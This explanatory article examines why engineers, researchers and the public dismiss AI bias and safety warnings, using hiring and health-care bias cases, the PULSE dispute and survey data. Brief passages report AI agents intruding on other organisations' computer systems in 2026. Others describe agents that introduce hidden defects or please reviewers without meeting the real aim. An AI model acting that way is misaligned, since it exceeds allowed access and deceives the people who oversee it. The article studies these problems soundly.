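# Why people dismiss AI ethics and near-term safety concerns, and what changes their minds

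## What does it mean to dismiss AI ethics or near-term safety?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems screen job applications, select patients for extra medical care and write software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, journalists and litigants have warned that some of these systems treat people unfairly or make costly mistakes, and that the mistakes may get harder to catch as the systems improve. Engineers, executives and members of the public often reject or ignore these warnings. To dismiss a concern is to reject or ignore it without weighing the evidence for it. Not everyone who rejects or ignores a warning is dismissing it in this sense. Some have weighed the evidence and found it weak, some have more urgent work, and some are afraid to speak.

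### The main terms

AI ethics is the study and practice of judging AI systems by their effects on people, including fairness, privacy, accountability and labour. In 2018 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of labelled photographs to help researchers check face-analysis software for bias. The photographs came from the photo site Flickr, and plaintiffs sued under an Illinois privacy law because nobody had properly asked the people in them for permission. IBM withdrew the dataset immediately, as Xiang recounts in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2024). The dataset served fairness at the expense of privacy, a kind of conflict that AI ethics often deals with.

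Near-term harms are the harms people suffer from AI systems that are already in use or soon will be, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation, and dangerous advice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges harm of this kind in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. He says employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Workday denies wrongdoing. No court has yet decided whether the harm occurred.

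Algorithmic bias means that an algorithm systematically treats one group of people worse than another, or is less accurate for them. In a well-known case, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra support. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared patients with the same risk score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

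Scalable safety covers methods meant to keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them. This is difficult because, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) may work faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise. A small version of this problem already appears in a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a defect with no outward sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects.

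Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. No past incident can illustrate it, so the closest thing to a concrete example is the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 33,000 people signed. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) cite the letter in *Competing narratives in AI ethics* as an example of the view that development should slow down because AI systems are bound to become too powerful.

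### Five responses to a warning

People dismiss a concern when they set it aside without examining the evidence. Someone in reasoned disagreement has examined the evidence, thinks the concern is false, exaggerated or badly measured, and can name a finding that would change their mind. A person may also accept the concern but rank it below other work, or hand it to someone else, which is sensible when the recipient is told about it and has the knowledge and authority to act. Or they may share the concern entirely but stay silent because they would lose something by speaking.

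Distinguishing these responses matters because they call for different remedies. A reasoned critic should get better evidence, but evidence won't help with a silent colleague, who already agrees. Someone who has ranked the concern lower needs an argument about priorities. People's words are a poor guide to which response they are giving, as the following example shows.

### One hiring model, five answers

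Suppose a company tests a model that decides which job applications a recruiter will see. The test set contains applications from 200 women and 200 men, and half of each group are qualified. The model selects 60 of the 100 qualified women and 80 of the 100 qualified men. It also selects 30 unqualified women and 10 unqualified men, for a total of 90 women and 90 men.

Fairness researchers would score this model in more than one way. Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates across groups, and the model has them, at 45% each. Equal opportunity, in the definition that *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* gives, asks for equal true positive rates among those who qualify. In symbols:

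P(selected | qualified, woman) = P(selected | qualified, man)

Here the left side is 0.60 and the right side is 0.80, so the model rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. Overall selection rates would not show this disparity.

The numbers are invented, but the worry has a precedent. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes a system that Amazon started building in 2014 and trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

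A sceptic could fairly reply that this story is old and concerns an old system. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave language models pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. The one model from 2023 passed male candidates more often, by 1.92 percentage points. Of twelve later models, ten passed female candidates more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. So anyone who warns about bias in a particular model has to test that model. In the example, the company has tested its model, and five colleagues respond.

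**"The data did it"** may be the right diagnosis, and it fits what happened at Amazon, but using it as a reason to stop there is dismissal, since the model rejects the same women whatever the cause. The diagnosis is also often incomplete. In the health-care case, the developers chose to predict what a patient would cost, and American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues more broadly that a model's architecture, training strategy and loss function (the formula for error that training tries to reduce) can widen or narrow such gaps, even where a perfectly balanced dataset is out of reach. The company can settle the matter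 by retraining the model with a different target or loss function and running the test again, and a colleague who proposes this is not dismissing the concern.

**"Human recruiters are worse"** is a factual claim, and the evidence on it is split. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. It used a ratio in which 1 means that women and men in the CV database are equally likely to be chosen, and lower values mean too few women. The AI's top recommendations scored 0.699, recruiters who searched without the AI scored 0.813, and recruiters who looked at the AI's list before searching scored 0.854. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, so some of the difference between the last two figures may come from the kind of job. The ratio also measures only who is chosen, not how many qualified women the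 process misses.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found the reverse in an American field experiment. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews for technology jobs, and the share of women on the AI's shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be doing well in the labour market a year later. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes another study in which applicants interviewed by an AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by a person. Human recruiters do not always favour men, either. *On the trajectory of discrimination*, a meta-analysis of 85 field audits of employers, found that from 2009 the preference for men had vanished or slightly reversed in mixed and male-typed jobs, which both scientists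 and laypeople failed to predict.

A colleague who thinks the model beats the company's own recruiters is disagreeing with reasons if they know some of this, and guessing if they haven't looked. To settle the question, the company could put the same applicants through both processes and compare how many qualified women each one loses, using a standard of "qualified" that does not simply copy past hiring decisions. Even if the model did better, the company could still repair it. For a related reason, Xiang calls the contest between human and machine a red herring. AI reflects the society and the people that produce it, Xiang argues, and the useful question is how to make it fairer. If the colleague adds "so launch it now and fix the gap in the spring", they are ranking the concern lower. That is defensible if the spring date is real and someone has estimated how many applicants will be lost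 in the meantime.

**"That is for the legal team."** Lawyers do have a part here, because both bias and some of its fixes carry legal risk. In June 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday must face claims covering Black applicants, women and workers over 40, and Sellers notes that employers can be liable for bias in tools they buy from others. Xiang warns that American courts might strike down many of the fixes researchers have proposed, such as separate score thresholds for different groups, because the Supreme Court has moved towards forbidding different treatment by group, even as a remedy. But lawyers cannot retrain the model, and they may never learn of the gap unless an engineer shows them the figures. Whether this answer is a handover or a dismissal depends on whether the colleague then gave the legal team the test results and whether anyone there can delay the launch.

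**"I agree but cannot say so."** People who stay silent under pressure are not dismissing the concern, though in a meeting they may appear to be, since they say nothing and the launch goes ahead. A private conversation or an anonymous survey can reveal that they agree. The five people familiar with Amazon's tool who described it to Reuters spoke only on condition of anonymity. This does not prove that anyone had pressed them to keep quiet, but it does show that people with detailed knowledge of a fault may not want to be named when they discuss it.

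**"That is politics."** People who say this are usually dismissing the concern, but the objection has a serious version. If the share of qualified people differs between two groups, a model cannot in general satisfy both equalized odds (the same rates of correct and mistaken selection in each group) and calibration (a given score meaning the same chance of being qualified, whatever the group). Somebody has to choose between them, and *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes that choice as a political act and not a purely technical one, because it shifts burdens from some people to others. A colleague can therefore reasonably ask who gave the team authority to pick equal opportunity as its standard. The dismissive version wrongly treats leaving the model alone as neutral. *Five views on the foundations of data science*, drawing on the researcher Abeba Birhane, counts the decision not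 to look for bias as a choice that reflects values, like any other. To tell disagreement from dismissal, one can ask the colleague which measure they would accept instead; they are dismissing the concern only if they would accept none.

### The same test for a worry about oversight

Suppose a software team lets an AI agent write code and relies on an engineer to read it before release. One member worries that this check will fail as the agent takes on harder work. Replying that the engineer would notice is dismissal if nobody has tested that claim. The team could settle the question for its current agent by planting known defects and counting how many the engineer finds. It has reason to expect a poor result, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

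A stronger reply is "Other AI systems check code better than we do." *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that simple human oversight is hard to scale and that AI often outperforms it. But the checking system may also have blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that an agent trained on flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws where later human reviewers are unlikely to see them. The team would need to know whether the AI checker finds the defects that people miss.

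A manager might also accept the worry but give it low priority, reasoning that no proven remedy is available to buy. There is some support for this reasoning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, it is too early to rank the candidate methods for agents in real use. The manager could still limit what the agent may do without review. If someone says "The safety team handles that," or a worried engineer stays silent, the same follow-up questions are needed as in the hiring case.

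### Why advocates join the two concerns, and why some object

Advocates often raise near-term harms and scalable safety together because the faults are similar. The health-care developers trained their algorithm on cost as a stand-in for illness, and it did well by some measures of accuracy while underestimating the needs of Black patients. An agent trained to satisfy a reviewer can similarly produce work that looks right to the reviewer but isn't. In both cases, someone has to test for the difference between the stand-in and the real aim, and have the power to act on the result. Overseeing agents is also a present problem, so a person can care about scalable safety without holding any view on existential risk.

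The objections have some substance. An auditor can count the qualified women a model has rejected, but claims about how people will supervise much more capable systems involve extrapolation, and a listener who distrusts the extrapolation may dismiss the count too. The complaints can also seem to contradict each other. Critics of biased systems often say that AI doesn't work as advertised, while those who fear future systems, as Watson and colleagues observe, expect it to work too well. Even a perfect method for making an agent follow instructions would not settle whose instructions it should follow, and much of AI ethics starts from that question. Some advocates on each side also see the other as a competitor for attention, and they have quarrelled over it in public.

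### A short timeline

Amazon began work on its hiring tool in 2014, and Amodei and colleagues described the problem of scalable oversight in 2016. IBM's Diversity in Faces and the Reuters report on Amazon date from 2018, and the health-care study dates from 2019. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act reached the US Senate in February 2022. In 2023, the open letter called for a pause, Mobley sued Workday, and New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools took effect. President Biden issued his executive order on AI that October. The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act in June 2024. The Workday ruling came in June 2026, and *Looks Fine to Me*, on people's oversight of AI agents, came out in October 2026.

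## How common is dismissal among researchers and the public?

Very few people say that nothing about AI worries them. In what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far, 1.4% of those who answered an open question about their greatest worry wrote that they had none. In an American poll in September 2026, 4% of adults said it was not at all important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems. Neither figure measures dismissal, because pollsters record people's conclusions and not how they reached them. An engineer may have read all the relevant studies before answering "not concerned", and someone who answers "very concerned" may still ignore a bias test at work. Surveys can still show how rare open indifference is, which concerns people put first, and how far researchers' views differ from everyone else's.

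### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who had recently published on AI. The team, at University College London (UCL), identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI papers on a preprint server and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in June and July 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, leaving out any without recorded consent. The paper's response rate of 7.6% is the share of those invited who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and the results are based on 4.3%.

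Most respondents were men (81%), and most worked in universities or research organisations (77%). They came from 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English.

The survey's best-known result comes from an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In all, 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories. Some answers received two or three labels, so the published shares add up to about 137%. These are some of the categories:

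| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

"Alignment" here means making AI systems act in line with human values and interests.

The 1.4% is about 50 people, one of whom wrote "Nothing, it's just a software." The true share is probably higher, since people who find the subject tiresome are less likely to open a survey about it. But even if people with no worries were one-tenth as likely as everyone else to respond, their real share would be only about 12%. Another 542 respondents left the box blank, perhaps because they had no worries or were in a hurry. Counting all of them as unworried would raise the 1.4% to about 14%.

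Some answers in the other categories may also reflect dismissal. A person whose greatest worry is hype might be dismissing every warning about powerful AI, or might have studied the systems closely and concluded that companies oversell them. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person) was not inevitable, 10% named hype and 1% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who thought it was inevitable, 2% named hype and 5% named existential risk or alignment.

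### Why one greatest worry cannot show what people dismiss

When a survey question lets people name only one harm, a low score can mean that they dismiss a harm or just that they rank another harm higher. For example, if a hundred researchers all take the same ten harms seriously and their choices are spread evenly, each harm scores 10% even though nobody has dismissed any of them.

In the UCL survey, only 4.5% of respondents named bias when they wrote about their greatest worry. But when the team asked about some concerns directly, a large majority agreed that they worried some members of the public would suffer more from AI than others, and almost all agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Most of the people who wrote about something else therefore share at least part of the concern behind the warnings about bias.

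The percentages also depend on how finely the researchers divided the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, describes labelling thousands of responses and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. "Existential risk" accounts for 3.4% of answers, but alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) have separate labels. Together these five labels could cover as many as 12% of answers, or fewer if some answers carry more than one label. Bias and inequality are also labelled separately, and together could cover up to 8.3%.

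O'Donovan and colleagues cite the 3% figure to counter the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. It shows that extinction is not the first thing on most researchers' minds, despite what newspapers suggest, but not whether the rest consider it impossible, unlikely, or less pressing than fake news.

### Women, men and responsibility

Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Since women made up only 18% of the sample, the overall figure mostly reflects men's answers. With equal numbers of women and men, it would have been about 6%. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider different groups. The gap between 8% and 4% cannot show that men dismiss bias, for the reason given earlier, but it means that a field's apparent priorities depend partly on who works in it. A mostly male research team may rank bias low without anyone having decided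 to.

Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. This surprised the UCL team, who note how easily developers of a technology can pass responsibility to its users. The open answers showed some sign of this. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which all place the problem with users rather than developers. Karanam adds that few of these answers described a particular case, so it is unclear who would be misusing what. Still, researchers can worry about misuse and also hold developers responsible, and many respondents evidently did both.

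The team also asked whether the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree than researchers elsewhere. This is the survey's closest measure of dismissal, though a person might agree after careful thought. Someone could also think the public worries too much about killer robots but not enough about credit scoring.

### How researchers compare with the public

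Researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the UK public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public.

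From a list of possible negative effects, researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Fourth place went to worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among researchers. The comparison is rough, since one sample was international and the other British. Researchers expected larger benefits than the public did, but the similar choices count against the idea that they are more optimistic because they don't see the harms.

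Bao, Calice and Brossard reached a compatible result in 2025 by another route. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with a sample of the public, and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups whose answers follow similar patterns. O’Donovan and colleagues report how the groups compared:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
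| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

About five of the scientists were indifferent. The largest group expected AI to bring both great risks and great benefits, so enthusiasm for the technology did not usually come with denial of its dangers. The 20.6% who were simply positive are probably the best place to look for dismissal in this table. Some of them may never have thought about the risks, and others may have judged them small. The response rate was about 8%, so, as with the UCL survey, the views of the scientists who didn't respond are unknown.

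The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of the public with 1,013 AI experts also found the experts more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. Similarly, in a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

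### The dispute over asking about extinction

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts gives a very different picture of researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

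This is compatible with the UCL result. A researcher can believe that AI has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and still write "misinformation" when asked for a single greatest worry, because misinformation is already here. But the results leave such different impressions that researchers have also disputed how the questions were framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that AI Impacts had written many of its questions from the standpoint of people who worry about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for a probability, which they argue treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how unsure and divided they are, and leaves no room for them to describe the risk in their own terms.

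Grace has published a reply to questions about the survey's methods. There is a reasonable case for asking about extinction directly, since respondents were free to answer zero and an open question with room for one worry will miss anything people rank second. The objection is also reasonable, because a detailed question may lead people to give a number for something they had hardly considered. The open question probably understates how many researchers take the risk seriously, and the direct question probably overstates how much they think about it.

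More recent forecasts show how informed people can disagree about the subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts attributed roughly two thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if its capabilities advance rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as many as a tenth of the world's people, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Forecasters who give that reason for a low estimate have weighed the concern, and others can later check whether smaller disasters do lead to such rules.

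### Researchers' views since 2024

The UCL team collected its answers in mid-2024, and events since then may have changed some minds. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems during 2026. Industry leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then called for a more moderate pace of development.

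In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If the respondents are typical of the field, wanting to slow down is no longer a fringe position among researchers. The strength of this evidence depends on who answered and on the exact question. A researcher who would slow down if every company did might refuse to do so alone, so the answer will depend on which case the survey mentions.

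The figure also cannot show a change since the UCL survey, because the two questions differ. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AI "should be developed as quickly as possible", and someone content with the present pace would say no both to that and to slowing AI down.

In July 2026, 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among them. The statement shows that concern about losing control of AI systems extends to senior leadership at the companies that build them. The signatures don't establish what share of employees agree, because people who didn't sign may have declined or may never have seen the statement.

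The choice of participants also matters in expert studies. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a project in which 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks by urgency. These specialists are well placed to compare risks, but they don't represent engineers who have never thought much about the subject, who are the people most likely to dismiss a warning.

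### What the American public thinks about the pace of AI

Polls in 2026 found majorities of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down. Hendrix collected five of them:

| Pollster and dates | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
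| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Use moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

The Quinnipiac and CBS polls took place about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. CBS asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 37% chose to keep the current pace. Quinnipiac offered the options of stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated", and only 14% chose the current pace. The polls differed in other ways, but the safety wording probably accounts for much of the gap, because it gives people a reason to slow down and implies that the delay will end. Someone could cite the Quinnipiac poll as evidence that the public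 is alarmed, or the CBS poll as evidence that it is divided.

People who are comfortable with the pace of AI development may still worry about its harms, which a poll question about speed alone would miss. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% thought the speed of development was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, who said "the speed doesn't really bother me" but worried that people would overuse AI, lose personal connections and grow lazy.

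Answers to other questions show broad agreement. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans held both views.

The same pattern appears in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. But 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI. Since at most 9% did not say so, at least 16% of adults must have had little or no concern about the threat to human survival and still favoured guardrails. That is most of the less concerned group, so an advocate who treats doubts about extinction as doubts about AI safety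 in general will misjudge many of these people.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Two years earlier, the UCL researchers had also put malicious use at the top of their list.

Public concern is not new, either. Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in November 2021, and 38% in December 2022. The figure jumped to 52% by August 2023, in the months after the release of ChatGPT, when many people first used a chatbot of this kind. It has barely changed since. In June 2026 it was again 52%, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

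Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a larger change with a blunter question. The share who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though it had already been 40% in 2023. Another 52% thought it did equal amounts of each. Adults under 30 changed most, from 36% to 47%. In the same survey, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, so growing familiarity has not ended the worry.

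### Concern and priority

People who are concerned about AI may still want other problems dealt with first, and AI falls well behind when pollsters compare it with other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that the economy also ranked first in Pew's October polling. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran topped voters' lists in Gallup's polling later that month.

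People can worry about AI's effect on jobs without making it a priority. In the Gallup survey on attitudes to AI, 79% of Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. But when Gallup (2026) asked Americans an open question in July 2026 about the most important problem facing the country, about 28% named an economic problem and only 1% named unemployment or jobs. Millions of people evidently expect AI to destroy jobs but do not consider employment the country's main problem today. These views are consistent, since people can reasonably put current living costs ahead of job losses they expect over ten years.

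Rankings like these have the same flaw as the UCL question about a single greatest worry, because they force one concern to displace another. The results also depend on how people label their concerns. Someone who fears that AI will push down wages may well answer "the economy". A low rank for AI on a list of national problems could therefore mean that people dismiss concerns about AI, that they have weighed those concerns and put other problems first, or that they have reported them under another name.

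Concern about AI can become a priority when the issue is local. EconoTimes also mentions a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People can form a view on a nearby building without weighing forecasts about the future of AI. But they may oppose it because of noise or electricity prices, so their opposition is weak evidence of concern about biased or unsafe systems.

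Some people are held back by a feeling that they can do nothing. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his greatest concern about AI was job losses, including his own, and that he had no way to control what happened. A poll can accurately record his worry without showing whether he would act on it.

### What the surveys leave unmeasured

The public polling described above mostly covers pace, jobs, safety and human control, and includes little about biased decisions. Gallup came close to the subject when it asked Americans how AI compares with people at various tasks. They still tended to think AI was worse at recommending hires, and this view had hardly changed since 2023, even as doubts about AI drivers and financial advisers eased. But someone can think a hiring tool performs badly without having considered whether it is worse for women. High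 general concern about AI therefore doesn't show that the public accepts warnings about algorithmic bias.

Measuring dismissal itself would take a different kind of study. Researchers could show people a specific test result, such as the one for the invented hiring model, and ask those who would do nothing about it what finding would change their minds. Their answers would still be private and have no consequences, which is rarely true of decisions at work before a product launch.

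Such a study would also need to reach people at companies, which make many of the decisions about whether to test, delay or release a product. More than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, where someone who shares a concern about bias may never be in a position to act on it.

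## Why do technically trained people set ethics aside?

Most AI researchers can name a worry in surveys, but in their own projects they often leave it to somebody else. Their reasons sound professional: the tool is neutral, the data caused the bias, the question is a social one, or the decision belongs to another person. Each reason is sometimes correct, but it also lets people set a warning aside without examining it, because they feel no duty to examine what lies outside their job.

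### "The tool is neutral"

One view is that a machine-learning method is like a kitchen knife, and only the person using it can do wrong. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) notes that this view rarely appears in print, but that some familiar remarks are related to it: nobody can predict long-term effects, social effects are outside a researcher's expertise, and critics of a biased system should blame whoever deployed it with bad data.

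This makes it hard to count how many people believe tools are neutral. Many researchers in the University College London survey worried most about misuse, which fits the knife comparison. But most also held creators responsible for their systems' effects, which someone who really thought tools were neutral would not do. Explicit belief in neutrality is probably a minority view.

Technically trained people can easily set ethics aside through the way they habitually read numbers. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers consistently measured performance as average correctness, with equal weight for every test case, and never discussed the choice. Suppose a face-recognition system is right about 95% of 900 lighter-skinned people and 70% of 100 darker-skinned people. Its average accuracy is 92.5%, which beats a rival system that is right about 92% of each group. If the two groups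 counted equally, the rival would win by 92% to 82.5%.

A reasonable person could still prefer the uneven system, which makes 75 mistakes where the rival makes 80, but that preference involves a judgement about whose mistakes matter. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) argues that data scientists who try to stay neutral usually end up preserving existing social arrangements, whatever they intend. An engineer who accepts the standard average fits this pattern, because they favour the larger group without meaning to.

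### "The bias is in the data"

In June 2020 this belief caused a public quarrel between two well-known researchers. On 19 June a Twitter user posted a demonstration of PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. The next day someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reports that it also made Muhammad Ali look white and gave white features to Asian women.

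PULSE generates a new face that matches a pixelated photograph when the face is pixelated too, as a news report in the AI Incident Database explains. It cannot recover the detail that the photograph has lost. Many different faces would match, and PULSE searches for one among those that StyleGAN, a separate image generator, can produce.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and that if it were trained on photographs from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had helped show that commercial face-analysis software was less accurate for darker-skinned women. She replied that she was sick of this framing and that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to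 dataset bias."

According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), LeCun answered that he had meant this one model, and that bias has much worse consequences in a deployed product than in an academic paper. He suggested that engineers, more than researchers, needed to choose their data carefully. In a thread of 17 tweets, partly reproduced in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he denied that data was the only cause and listed four others: the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective function and how people deploy it. He still thought data was the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features from raw input, whereas people used to design them by hand. Gebru wrote that she had better things to do and left the conversation. LeCun later said he regretted that the way he had communicated had become the story. On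 28 June he quit Twitter, asking people to stop attacking Gebru.

They were arguing partly about causes and partly about who has to act. On causes, the PULSE team's investigation gives LeCun some support. In a section added to *PULSE* (2020), the team considered three explanations: StyleGAN might produce few faces of people of colour, PULSE might exclude those faces by restricting its search to realistic-looking ones, or the search might miss them even though they were available. The team concluded that StyleGAN did seem to produce white faces much more often. Synced reports that they cited an analysis of generated portraits in which 72.6% of the faces were White and 10.1% Black.

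But people made several decisions between the photographs and the white Obama, and other decisions could have made the disparity smaller or larger:

- **Which component to build on.** The PULSE team chose StyleGAN for its image quality and took on its preference for white faces. Loosening its constraints further generally gave them unrealistic faces or images that weren't faces at all, so fairness had a technical cost here.

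- **Which photographs to test.** The team noticed the bias on natural photographs from outside their test set. Test photographs with more variety might have exposed it before the program reached the public.

- **Which errors to punish.** El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of the researchers who replied to LeCun, pointed to the loss function. Imagine a much simpler program that predicts only the brightness of a person's skin, from a pixelated photograph that fits ten people in its training data equally well. Seven of them have a brightness of 0.8 and three have 0.3. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 0.65. If it minimises the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 0.8. For the three darker-skinned people the error is 0.35 with the mean and 0.5 with the median, though the data are identical. El Mhamdi expected absolute error to give more Black faces,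 and in this example it does the reverse, but the loss function clearly matters. The median also turns a 70% majority in the data into 100% of the predictions, which is the sort of amplification that another participant warned about.

- **Which method to use.** *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) compared several programs that do PULSE's job after training them on the same unbalanced set of faces. All of them reconstructed white faces faithfully. They lightened the faces of underrepresented groups, and the effect looked strongest in PULSE and two other methods that nobody had designed with fairness in mind. Some of the less biased methods gave blurrier pictures.

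- **What the system is for.** After the quarrel Andrew Ng, a prominent AI educator, wrote a letter, *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, about an imaginary system for lenders whose training data contain no bias at all. It could still produce biased outcomes. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness went wrong in a similar way.

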